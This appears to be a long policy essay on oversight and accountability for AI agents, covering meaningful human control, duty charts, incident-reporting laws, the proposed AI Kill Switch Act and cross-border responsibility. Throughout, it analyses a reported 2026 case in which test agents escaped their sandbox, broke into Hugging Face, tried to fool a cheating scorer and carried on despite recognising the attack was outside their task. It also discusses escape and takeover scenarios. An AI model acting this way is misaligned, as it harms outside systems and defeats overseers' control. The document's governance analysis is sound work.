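### Meaningful human control

It is unfair to give someone a duty without the power to carry it out. The idea of meaningful human control, which comes from debates about autonomous weapons, is an attempt to describe that power. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) tries to turn these conditions into advice for engineers.

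The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate incomplete tracking with a self-driving car that responds perfectly to every reason to brake or change lanes but ignores its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and what is morally at stake, so that others can fairly hold that person responsible.

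OpenAI's agents failed the tracking condition. They changed their behaviour because they expected an automated scorer to check for cheating, not because of OpenAI's reasons for keeping the test closed. The tracing condition is harder to judge. The staff who responded on 27 June understood fairly well what the agents were doing, but they may only have been able to give advice. The leaders who oversaw the repairs in July had more power but, by OpenAI's account, knew less. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A developer should therefore make sure that the same person has both the knowledge and the power.

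Safety also depends on which reasons the system tracks. An executive's wish to release a model on schedule is a human reason, but a system that tracked it perfectly could still be unsafe. Veluwenkamp argues that the system should track good reasons, whether or not they motivate the people in charge. Someone still has to work out what those reasons are and put them into a form an agent can use.

### Setting rules, inspecting and revising

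In September 2026, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, proposed a way to do this. Their example is the head of a research group who lets an AI agent manage her email. The agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every reply, there would be little point in having the agent, but if she only looked at overall patterns afterwards, she might notice a problem too late. Baum and colleagues would therefore have her do most of her work before and after the agent acts:

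1. She sets the rules. She writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her.
2. She lets the agent act. Its training, limits built into its software and outside barriers such as restricted network access should keep it within the rules. She steps in when the agent reaches one of the conditions for handing over.
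3. She inspects the record, looking for patterns as well as single mistakes. The agent may have had a good reason to decline each meeting, but she may find that it has mostly been turning away students, who tend to ask at short notice.
4. She revises the rules to protect time for students, makes sure that the change reaches the agent, and starts again.

Inspection catches errors, and it can also help her discover which rules she needs. She may not have realised she needed a rule about students until she saw the agent turning them away.

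Many of the agent's rules follow from duties she already has in her job, such as supervising students and keeping unpublished work confidential. Baum and colleagues argue that once she has delegated the work, she fulfils those duties by setting, checking and revising the agent's rules. Doing this only as a formality is not enough. If she can't properly oversee the agent, she has a duty not to use it.

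They think current agents probably fall short of what this kind of oversight requires, and that people should put off high-risk uses until agents improve. That rule is sensible for an office assistant but harder to apply to a safety test, because a developer may need to run a model to find out how far people can trust it. A test therefore needs stronger outside barriers than ordinary use.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

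Suppose the group leader does all this carefully, and the agent still sends a colleague's unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. Baum and colleagues say she owes the colleague an answer even if she is not at fault, based on Kiener's concept of strict moral answerability. She might justify what happened, excuse it, deny that the agent caused it, or apologise. Blame becomes appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse it. She owes an answer even if she cannot reconstruct why the agent did it.

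The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. If nobody could have foreseen the leak, she apparently had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that she had one earlier, when she could have taken precautions against leaks in general. This reply is convincing for leaks, because anyone who handles manuscripts knows that they can leak. It would be less convincing for a kind of harm that nobody had ever thought of, but AI developers can't claim that about loss of control.

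This account also helps with omissions, which Kiener's earlier work did not address. Baum and colleagues judge the group leader partly by whether her inspections were adequate to the risk, so failing to read the agent's records counts against her. If the agent's software was also defective, its provider owes the colleague a full answer too, without reducing what the group leader owes.

However, an answer is worth little if the person giving it also decides whether it is good enough, so answerability requires someone else who can ask follow-up questions. OpenAI published a long account of the July break-in, for example, but did not name whoever approved the restart.

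### Four ways for oversight to fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures:

- **Specification:** the person in charge leaves something important out of the rules, or writes rules that don't suit the job.
- **Translation:** the rules are good, but the software does not put them into a form that the agent can follow. For example, a rule to protect students' meetings might become a filter for messages containing the word "student".
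- **Compliance:** the agent acts against the rules, and neither its training nor the barriers around it prevent this.
- **Inspection:** nobody checks the agent's conduct against the rules, or the records are too poor for anyone to do so.

The group leader answers for bad rules and careless inspection. The provider answers for failures of translation and compliance, and for unusable records.

The Hugging Face break-in probably involved at least three of these failures. Attacks became much rarer when OpenAI reran the test with ChatGPT's instructions and software, which suggests that the original rules were poor. Some agents described the attack as outside their task and carried on, which is a clear failure of compliance. OpenAI also failed to inspect what the agents were doing, because it ran the test without monitors. It is accountable for all three failures because it was both the provider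 and the user.

Failures of translation and compliance can look the same. One way to tell them apart is to make the rule clearer and run the agent again. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar when it replayed its test of Claude Mythos 5, and telling the model more about its target did not reduce the attacks. This suggests a compliance failure, which clearer instructions alone would probably not have fixed.

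### Lucky rules and empty paperwork

One objection to the account concerns moral luck. Suppose two group leaders write equally careful rules, but only one leader's agent meets a case that the rules don't cover. Baum and colleagues accept that luck still matters, though it now affects whether the rules fit the cases that arise rather than whether the agent behaves well in a particular case. They reply that both leaders are answerable for whatever falls within their roles, and that someone who could not have been expected to foresee a case has an excuse. But in practice, nobody demands an answer from the leader whose agent caused no trouble, so an inspector who wants to treat the two equally has to examine tests that went well, too.

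Another objection is that the process may create an illusion of control. A company can write rules, schedule inspections and file reports without changing how it acts. Baum and colleagues admit that their account does not prevent this, though they think it makes the illusion easier to detect. It does so only if someone who did not produce the paperwork examines it and can insist on changes.

The most important limit for AI developers is that Baum and colleagues describe only one person overseeing one or more agents. They expressly leave out cases where the overseer is an institution, several people share the job, or agents negotiate with each other. All of these applied at OpenAI in July. A company therefore also needs a way to divide the duties among its staff.

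### Taking responsibility voluntarily

When many people are answerable for the same harm, victims may not know whom to approach, so it would help if someone volunteered to answer for it. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever her autonomous weapons did. Kiener objects that blaming the commander is inappropriate if she is not at fault, even if she agreed to it, and that her agreement is unnecessary if she is at fault.

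Kiener thinks that people can nevertheless make themselves answerable just by saying so, much as they make promises. Someone who promises to help a friend move house creates a new duty, and the friend can then insist on the help or release them from the promise. Similarly, someone harmed by an AI system has an interest in being owed an explanation rather than just receiving one as a favour. An engineer can come to owe them one by taking responsibility, even after the harm. The engineer must have had some part in building or using the system, because a stranger who claimed responsibility might insult the victim or draw attention away from the people involved.

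Kiener concedes that there may be no volunteers. He suggests that taking responsibility can be obligatory when the harm is severe and nobody else can do so meaningfully, and that it could be a condition of certain jobs. The second suggestion is more useful for AI developers. A company could require whoever approves a dangerous test to agree in writing to answer to anyone it harms. Signing would not make that person to blame for everything that went wrong, but it would give them a strong reason to ask about monitors before approving the test. They should be senior enough to refuse it. Otherwise a junior employee would absorb the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

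### Can a company's promise hold?

Companies can also take on duties voluntarily, but competition gives them reasons to drop those duties later. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if the safeguards for a threshold were not ready. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain red lines.

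A company that publishes a safety policy usually writes the next version too, so it can release itself from its own promises. By contrast, someone who promises to help a friend move can be released only by the friend. Some revisions are justified, since Collingridge's dilemma implies that developers should change their early rules as they learn more. But four competitors have loosened their promises to pause, and competition is a more likely explanation than each company discovering that its promise was too strict.

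OpenAI's later conduct is evidence that companies sometimes pause. In August it announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported this. OpenAI paused its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. No court ordered either pause, and both delayed the company's research. However, both followed serious containment failures, and OpenAI itself decided when to resume.

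*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, although agreement could be difficult. At the time, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training can free computers to serve customers, so a company may lose less by pausing than it appears to. A promise to pause is harder to keep when the company expects a rival to overtake it.

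A promise is more reliable if somebody else can enforce it. Suppose a developer promises to pause training until an outside assessor confirms that the agreed safeguards are working, and a one-month pause would cost it $300 million. The developer could place $500 million with a trustee, who would give the money away if training resumed before the assessor's confirmation. Breaking the promise would then cost more than keeping it. But the deposit would fail to deter the developer if it thought a month's lead was worth more than $500 million.

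Legislation would be stronger still because a company can't rewrite it alone. OpenAI says it wants Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do. Such requirements would help a developer that wants to be careful, because its rivals would have to take the same precautions.

### What developers have put in place

OpenAI had already divided up safety roles before the break-in. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The group can't overrule the leaders, who also have to worry about getting products out on time.

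OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet count on a model's training to prevent harm. These reviews alone would not have stopped the July break-in, because the main model involved never left the research stage.

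A safety case could help earlier. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It treats full safety cases as a distant goal.

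Requiring a safety case would shift the burden of proof to whoever wants to keep a system running. The responders on 27 June apparently saw no sufficient reason to stop the test. If OpenAI had needed a valid safety case to continue, the discovery that agents were moving through the network would have undermined the argument that the sandbox contained them. The test would have had to stop until somebody could show it was safe to resume. This only works if the person judging the safety case is willing to reject it.

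OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a model. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models stop too. But the decision can take much longer. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a fault in OpenAI's network settings to send a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check it three minutes later, but that stopping the job took two and a half hours.

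In August, OpenAI said that staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If the September alert was top-priority, staff missed that limit by a wide margin. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, so nobody has to make that decision under pressure.

Outside assessors can check whether a company follows its own rules. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed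 scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These limits can matter a great deal. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR could still say that one of Anthropic's own risk reports had understated the speed-up, which outsiders could hardly have discovered themselves. But unlike a bank examiner, METR is not backed by a public authority that can penalise the company.

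Microsoft has proposed duties for the models themselves. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), its draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. This is the right instruction for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but it might not have changed what they did, because many of them already recognised that the attack was outside their task. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and plans to use a revised version from 2027. The code also can't replace duties for people, because a model can't compensate a victim or be made to explain itself to a court.

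### A duty chart for a dangerous test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an unreleased model can hack into companies. It plans to switch off the model's filters and run several hundred agents for two weeks. Before starting, it could fill in a chart like this one, with a named person for each duty and a deputy to cover nights and holidays. The last column compares the chart with what happened at OpenAI.

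| Duty | Who holds it | What they must do | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | The researcher running the test, with approval from a safety reviewer on another team | List the permitted targets and networks, and replace every safeguard that the test removes | OpenAI removed the filters and ran no monitors on the test |
| Watch the agents | A monitoring lead who does not report to the researcher | Respond to alerts immediately and read a sample of the agents' records every day | OpenAI did not discover the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended |
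| Stop the test | Any responder on call, without asking permission | Stop every agent if one reaches the internet or moves into a system outside the test | Responders found agents moving through the network on 27 June and advised that the test could continue |
| Restart it | A senior executive who has read all the earlier alerts | Record the reasons and send them to the board's safety committee | Testing resumed on 7 July; OpenAI has not named who approved this |
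| Tell people | An incident officer | Tell everyone on the chart within an hour, and any affected company within a day | A team saw the message board in May, but the leaders handling the July repairs apparently did not know of it |
| Answer to outsiders | The executive who approved the test | Explain to victims, regulators and assessors who decided what, and why | OpenAI published a report and answered as a company |

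The duty to stop the test would have made the biggest difference. If the responders had followed it on 27 June, when they already had the information they needed, the test would have ended two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. Few people would have thought in advance to forbid a message board in a package service. But the sandbox was the main safeguard left, so it should have been obvious beforehand that any sign of agents getting out of it was a reason to stop.

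A strict rule would also cause false alarms. If it stopped tests 20 times a year for half a day each, researchers would lose ten days of testing and would probably ask for a looser rule. They might be right, since the company should revise the chart as it learns. But someone whose test the alarms have delayed should not decide whether to loosen the rule.

A duty to notify depends on a duty to monitor, because developers can only report incidents they know about. OpenAI could not have warned Hugging Face within a day, because it did not know that its agents were there. California law would not have filled this gap. KQED reports that the law requires developers to notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, but only if the incidents kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes safety evaluations like this one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*,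 written partly to comply with that law, covers only some internal uses of its models.

A chart for one test would also not have covered the first warnings, which came from training in May. The developer therefore needs similar charts for training runs, and the people with these duties need to see each other's alerts.

A chart also cannot prevent an executive from overruling everybody on it. If OpenAI's executives did dismiss a warning about monitoring, as the New York Times reported, they might have dismissed a chart too. But with a chart, they would have had to record their decision, and the board and outside assessors could have asked about it while there was still time. A company might prefer not to keep such a record because a plaintiff could later use it to prove recklessness, which is a reason for legislators to require one.

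The developer can stop a test only on computers it controls. OpenAI can halt its models within 35 seconds because they run on its own systems. If an agent copied itself to someone else's servers, nobody on the chart could switch it off, and the incident officer would need to know who could.

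## Who should act when control is being lost?

Once an AI agent is running on somebody else's servers, its developer can explain how it behaves, but only the servers' owner or a government can switch it off. Few owners or governments have a duty to do so. Most rules now in force require companies to report harm after it has happened, and most plans for a faster response have not been adopted.

### Three plans for an emergency

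Stix and colleagues wrote their 2025 playbook at Apollo Research, a safety research organisation. As Uuk and colleagues point out, the playbook concentrates on where a system runs, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, all of which people can set from outside. Most of the resulting duties fall on developers and deployers before anything goes wrong. The playbook's damage scale would work poorly as a warning, because an event stays on the lowest step until it has caused about $1.4 billion of damage.

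In 2025, two teams at RAND, an American research institute, looked first at the organisations that would have to respond. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) summarises their work. Somani and colleagues stress readiness within organisations and coordination between them. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that response planning is urgent and focus on the institutions it would need.

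Gruetzemacher's plan, published in May 2026, assigns authority according to how much disruption the response would cause. In a Class 0 incident, responders need to disrupt one data centre at most, and the developer can often manage alone. A Class 1 response restricts cloud regions or networks, which requires public authorities. A Class 2 response shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people and needs approval at the highest political level. Under the plan, responders should move up a class only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the response would do.

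The plan also separates accidents, such as trading agents that trigger each other, from adversarial cases, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, the plan calls for automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges, where trading stops for 15 minutes if the main American share index falls 7% in a day. For adversarial cases, Gruetzemacher proposes a series of deliberate steps, each needing approval from someone more senior than the last.

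One of Gruetzemacher's examples of a Class 0 incident is an agent that attacks outside systems through unknown software flaws until its developer shuts it down and moves the tests somewhere safer. OpenAI's agents did much the same two months later, but it is hard to say whether that incident was accidental or adversarial. The agents broke out and tried to deceive the scorer, but they did so to get a test result, and there was little sign that escaping human control was a goal in itself. Gruetzemacher concedes that the plan does not explain how to tell the two kinds apart during an incident. When stopping the system would cause little disruption, responders should stop it before they try to classify the incident.

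### Noticing that something is wrong

According to Covino and colleagues, no US federal rule requires developers to report incidents involving their internal models. In practice, detection depends on some company noticing the incident, and in July the victim noticed first but could not identify its attacker. Bailey (2026) reports in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that many experts assumed a foreign government was responsible. That mistake could be dangerous if the victim were a defence ministry.

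Covino and colleagues would spread the job more widely. They want AI developers and cloud companies to run a joint exchange for detecting and disrupting hostile agents, and they want agents that deal with critical infrastructure to carry identifiers that others can check. An escaped agent might not show its identifier, but that would at least make it look suspicious.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the plan and suggests that a response should still work when detection is poor. The July break-in is evidence against that suggestion, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents' attack at any time if it had known about it.

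### What developers have to report

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
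- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour do not count.

Under California's AI safety law, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or injury, it has to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. The report can be brief. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists its contents as the date, the nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of an advanced model. The state may pass reports to the federal government, but the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

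The July escape injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, which rules out the first three categories. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. A state lawyer could argue that this exclusion does not apply to the fourth category, because OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. But the lawyer would also have to show that the agents were deceiving OpenAI to get round its controls, and that this revealed a higher risk of catastrophe. Most of the agents were trying to fool a scorer. Bailey concludes that the escape triggered no duty to report in California, Illinois or New York.

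The 15-day reporting deadline would have been too long anyway. OpenAI's responders found agents moving through the company's network on 27 June. If the 15 days had started then, a report filed on the last permitted day would have arrived on 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face.

The EU's deadlines for reporting AI incidents depend on the type of harm. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights to an outside system), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. This is a better design for loss of control because the shortest deadlines apply to events that can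 spread.

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which includes a federal reporting duty, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Did the July break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Almost certainly not |
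| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm to people, property or infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days | Disputed, because of the exemption for research |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Resisting shutdown, hiding from monitors, pursuing an unintended goal, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | 15 days | Probably not, because it began in a test |

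### Who can order a system to stop

At present, the decision to halt a model is almost entirely up to its developer, which may have an internal system for doing so. California's emergency office can receive a report but can't order a shutdown. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, but that power is better suited to a months-long dispute than to a two-day attack.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Department of Homeland Security intervene faster. Companies would have to maintain the ability to cut off users and shut their systems down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use this ability after a covered incident. The Secretary would act through the government's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Companies would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for failing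 to maintain this ability and up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A company could spend billions on a model, use it only internally, and stay outside the law. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exclusion lapsed when OpenAI's agents reached the internet, but "other structured testing" has no such condition. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also notes that one of the models was unreleased. Lieu's draft, dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, would probably not have covered it.

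In other respects the bill is too broad. Its definition of loss of control includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding assistant that loosens a safety setting to finish its work would qualify, though a cabinet secretary doesn't need to handle such a case. The Secretary's orders would have to be proportionate, which helps. But the Secretary could issue one only after determining that an incident "has occurred", and so could not act against a model that was obviously about to escape. Congress could fix both problems by covering internal tests and allowing short-term orders based on a credible risk.

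In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it to pass before this Congress ends in early January, because its sponsors would otherwise have to reintroduce it. He would be in a better position in the next Congress, when House Democrats will hold the majority, and they have elected him to their fourth-highest post. The original version of a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from adding their own incident-reporting duties. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan has since outlined a version that keeps stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast found no new text.

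Senator John Kennedy planned his own AI kill switch bill in September. Senators in both parties expected no legislation to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator Mark Warner said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

### Containing a system on other people's machines

A shutdown order to a developer doesn't stop copies running elsewhere. A hosting company can usually cut off a customer that breaks its terms, but it may not know that the customer is an escaped agent. The Kill Switch Act would give the government no new power over a host that isn't a covered developer.

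Courts can sometimes authorize officials to act on computers they don't own. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to remove hackers' code from hundreds of privately owned computers in the United States, in many cases before their owners knew of it. The removal worked because investigators knew exactly what to look for and the code stayed where it was. An AI agent that moved between servers would be harder to find and remove.

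Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare to cut off networks and computing power, and to agree beforehand with other countries on how to do it together. No country could manage a widespread incident alone without violating others' sovereignty. Even then, completely shutting down the world's networks would be particularly difficult, as Vermeer, another RAND researcher, found in 2025.

Nobody decides to trip an automatic circuit breaker, so whoever chose its threshold should answer for a false alarm. This is an advantage, because people can debate a threshold calmly and in public, unlike a decision an official makes during an emergency.

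### Restarting and finding out what happened

Restarting is as dangerous as any other stage. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger. This happened within a day of OpenAI's restart on 7 July. The company had rebuilt the package service, but the agents still had the same incentives, and they got back onto the internet.

OpenAI made that decision alone, and the Kill Switch Act would leave much the same gap. Officials could check whether a company had obeyed an order, but the Act has no test for when the company may start again. Gruetzemacher proposes keeping each measure in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, then bringing systems back in a restricted mode. Whoever decides that a system is safe shouldn't depend on it for revenue.

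Gruetzemacher also wants governments to judge a recovery by whether it leaves people free to change course later. A recovery that restored electricity but left a few officials with permanent emergency powers would fail that test.

After an incident, somebody has to establish what happened. Most of the public record of the July break-in comes from OpenAI and from outside investigators who agreed with the company on which questions to ask. State attorneys general have demanded documents, but to prepare cases, not to produce a full account of the incident. The Kill Switch Act would require a company under an order to preserve the model and its records, which is essential, and would provide for a report to Congress.

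American aviation has a better arrangement for investigating accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently of the airlines and their regulator. The law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although the underlying facts can still be used as evidence. Airlines and pilots therefore have less reason to hide things from the board, and victims can still sue. An equivalent board for AI should also examine the government's response, because officials who ordered a shutdown too late should not investigate their own delay.

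### Needless, late and refused shutdowns

Suppose an official has to decide whether to shut down a model that thousands of banks and hospitals use. The shutdown would cost $1 billion. If the model escaped, the damage would cost $100 billion, and the evidence suggests a 5% chance of that. Waiting has an expected cost of $5 billion, so the official should order the shutdown. But in 19 out of 20 such cases the model would not have escaped, and the order would look like an expensive mistake. If officials lose their jobs over false alarms, they will learn to wait. They should have to explain what they knew and how carefully they checked it, but nobody should treat the lack of a disaster as proof that they were wrong.

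Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer that thought an order unnecessary could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer from the Secretary within five days would count as a refusal. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Requiring the developer to obey first is reasonable, because a company can recover from a week's unnecessary shutdown more easily than the public can recover from an AI system's escape.

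The company's customers would have no such rights. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that an order could interrupt businesses that depend on a model. The bill requires the Secretary to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but it offers no compensation. The US government is also generally immune from damages claims over decisions that involve policy judgement. It seems unfair for a few customers, such as hospitals, to bear the cost of a precaution that benefits the public.

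A case from June 2026 shows how everyone involved in a shutdown can disclaim responsibility for it. After Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department placed export controls on that model and on Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department could say it had never ordered a full shutdown, and Anthropic could say it had no other way to comply. Officials who restrict a system should have to answer for effects like these, which they could have learned about by asking the company first.

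The bill is weakest on late shutdowns. The Secretary "may" give an order but never has to, and American courts rarely review an agency's decision not to act. The Secretary must report to Congress after giving an order, but not after deciding against one, so an official who ignored a warning might leave no record of it. Congress could require the department to give written reasons whenever it receives a report of loss of control and does nothing.

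The penalty might not be enough to make a developer obey a shutdown order. A company that would lose $50 million a day by shutting its system down could decide to pay $20 million instead, though the Attorney General could ask a court to force it to comply. Refusal would at least settle who was to blame for what the system did next, because the developer could not claim that nobody had warned it.

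### When the harm crosses a border

California's complaint against OpenAI mentions access to foreign government databases, so governments may already have reason to ask what one state owes another when an AI system escapes.

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its organs do, but usually not for what private companies do on its territory. A company's conduct counts as the state's if the company exercises governmental authority, acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The test of control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because the United States had not controlled the operations in which they happened. Funding or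 regulating an AI company would be far from enough to meet this test.

OpenAI's break-in was therefore not an act of the United States. But the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Claude Mythos 5, is part of the British government. If its test had damaged computers abroad, Britain could not have said that a private company was responsible. Whether Britain had broken any international obligation would be a separate question.

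A state can also be responsible for its own failure to restrain a company. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration, and the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another. Under the modern version of this duty, called due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps to prevent significant cross-border harm, but it does not have to succeed. It must do more when the danger is greater and it knows about the danger. If the United States had required monitoring, checked it and still failed to stop an AI agent, it might have met its duty.

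After July 2026, the US government can hardly say it was unaware of the danger, and the lack of a federal duty to report internal incidents would count against it. But states disagree about whether they have a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept that they do, while the United States and Britain have doubted that there is enough state practice to establish one. An injured state would also struggle to find a court, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent. For now, the duty of due diligence is more useful as a standard to invoke in negotiations than as a route to compensation.

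### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the channel. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general. China's State Council used almost the same words but wrote "AI". Neither quoted sentence defines an incident or specifies who will answer, or how quickly.

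The two leaders also differ on how serious the danger is. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. The balloon incident of February 2023 supports them. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined even though the telephone line worked.

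Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, and China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Neither side announced limits on how capable AI may become, or any way to inspect the other's laboratories.

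Even so, the channel could matter in an emergency. If an American company's agents spread to Chinese servers, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating the spread as a military attack, and only China could lawfully switch those servers off. The two governments should agree in advance which events require a call, name an office on each side that answers at any hour, and practise using the channel.

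### Preparing for an escape or preventing one

Governments can start preparing now. Gruetzemacher argues that preparation is politically easier than slowing AI development and does not depend on solving alignment. Contact lists, circuit breakers and spare food supplies would also help in a cyberattack or power failure. Leaders are more likely to switch off the country's networks when they need to if they know it can survive a week without them. Preparation might also make an AI system less likely to attempt escape if its decision depends on its chances of success.

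But preparation can't help once control is gone for good. Gruetzemacher accepts this, and wants engineers to turn impossible recoveries into very expensive ones, for example by making sure that people can always physically shut down power stations. This may work for some dangers, but it is much less convincing against a system that persuades people to leave the power on. Gruetzemacher does not know which organisation could manage the whole effort. A response plan could also lead developers to take more risks if they come to think that somebody else will deal with the consequences.

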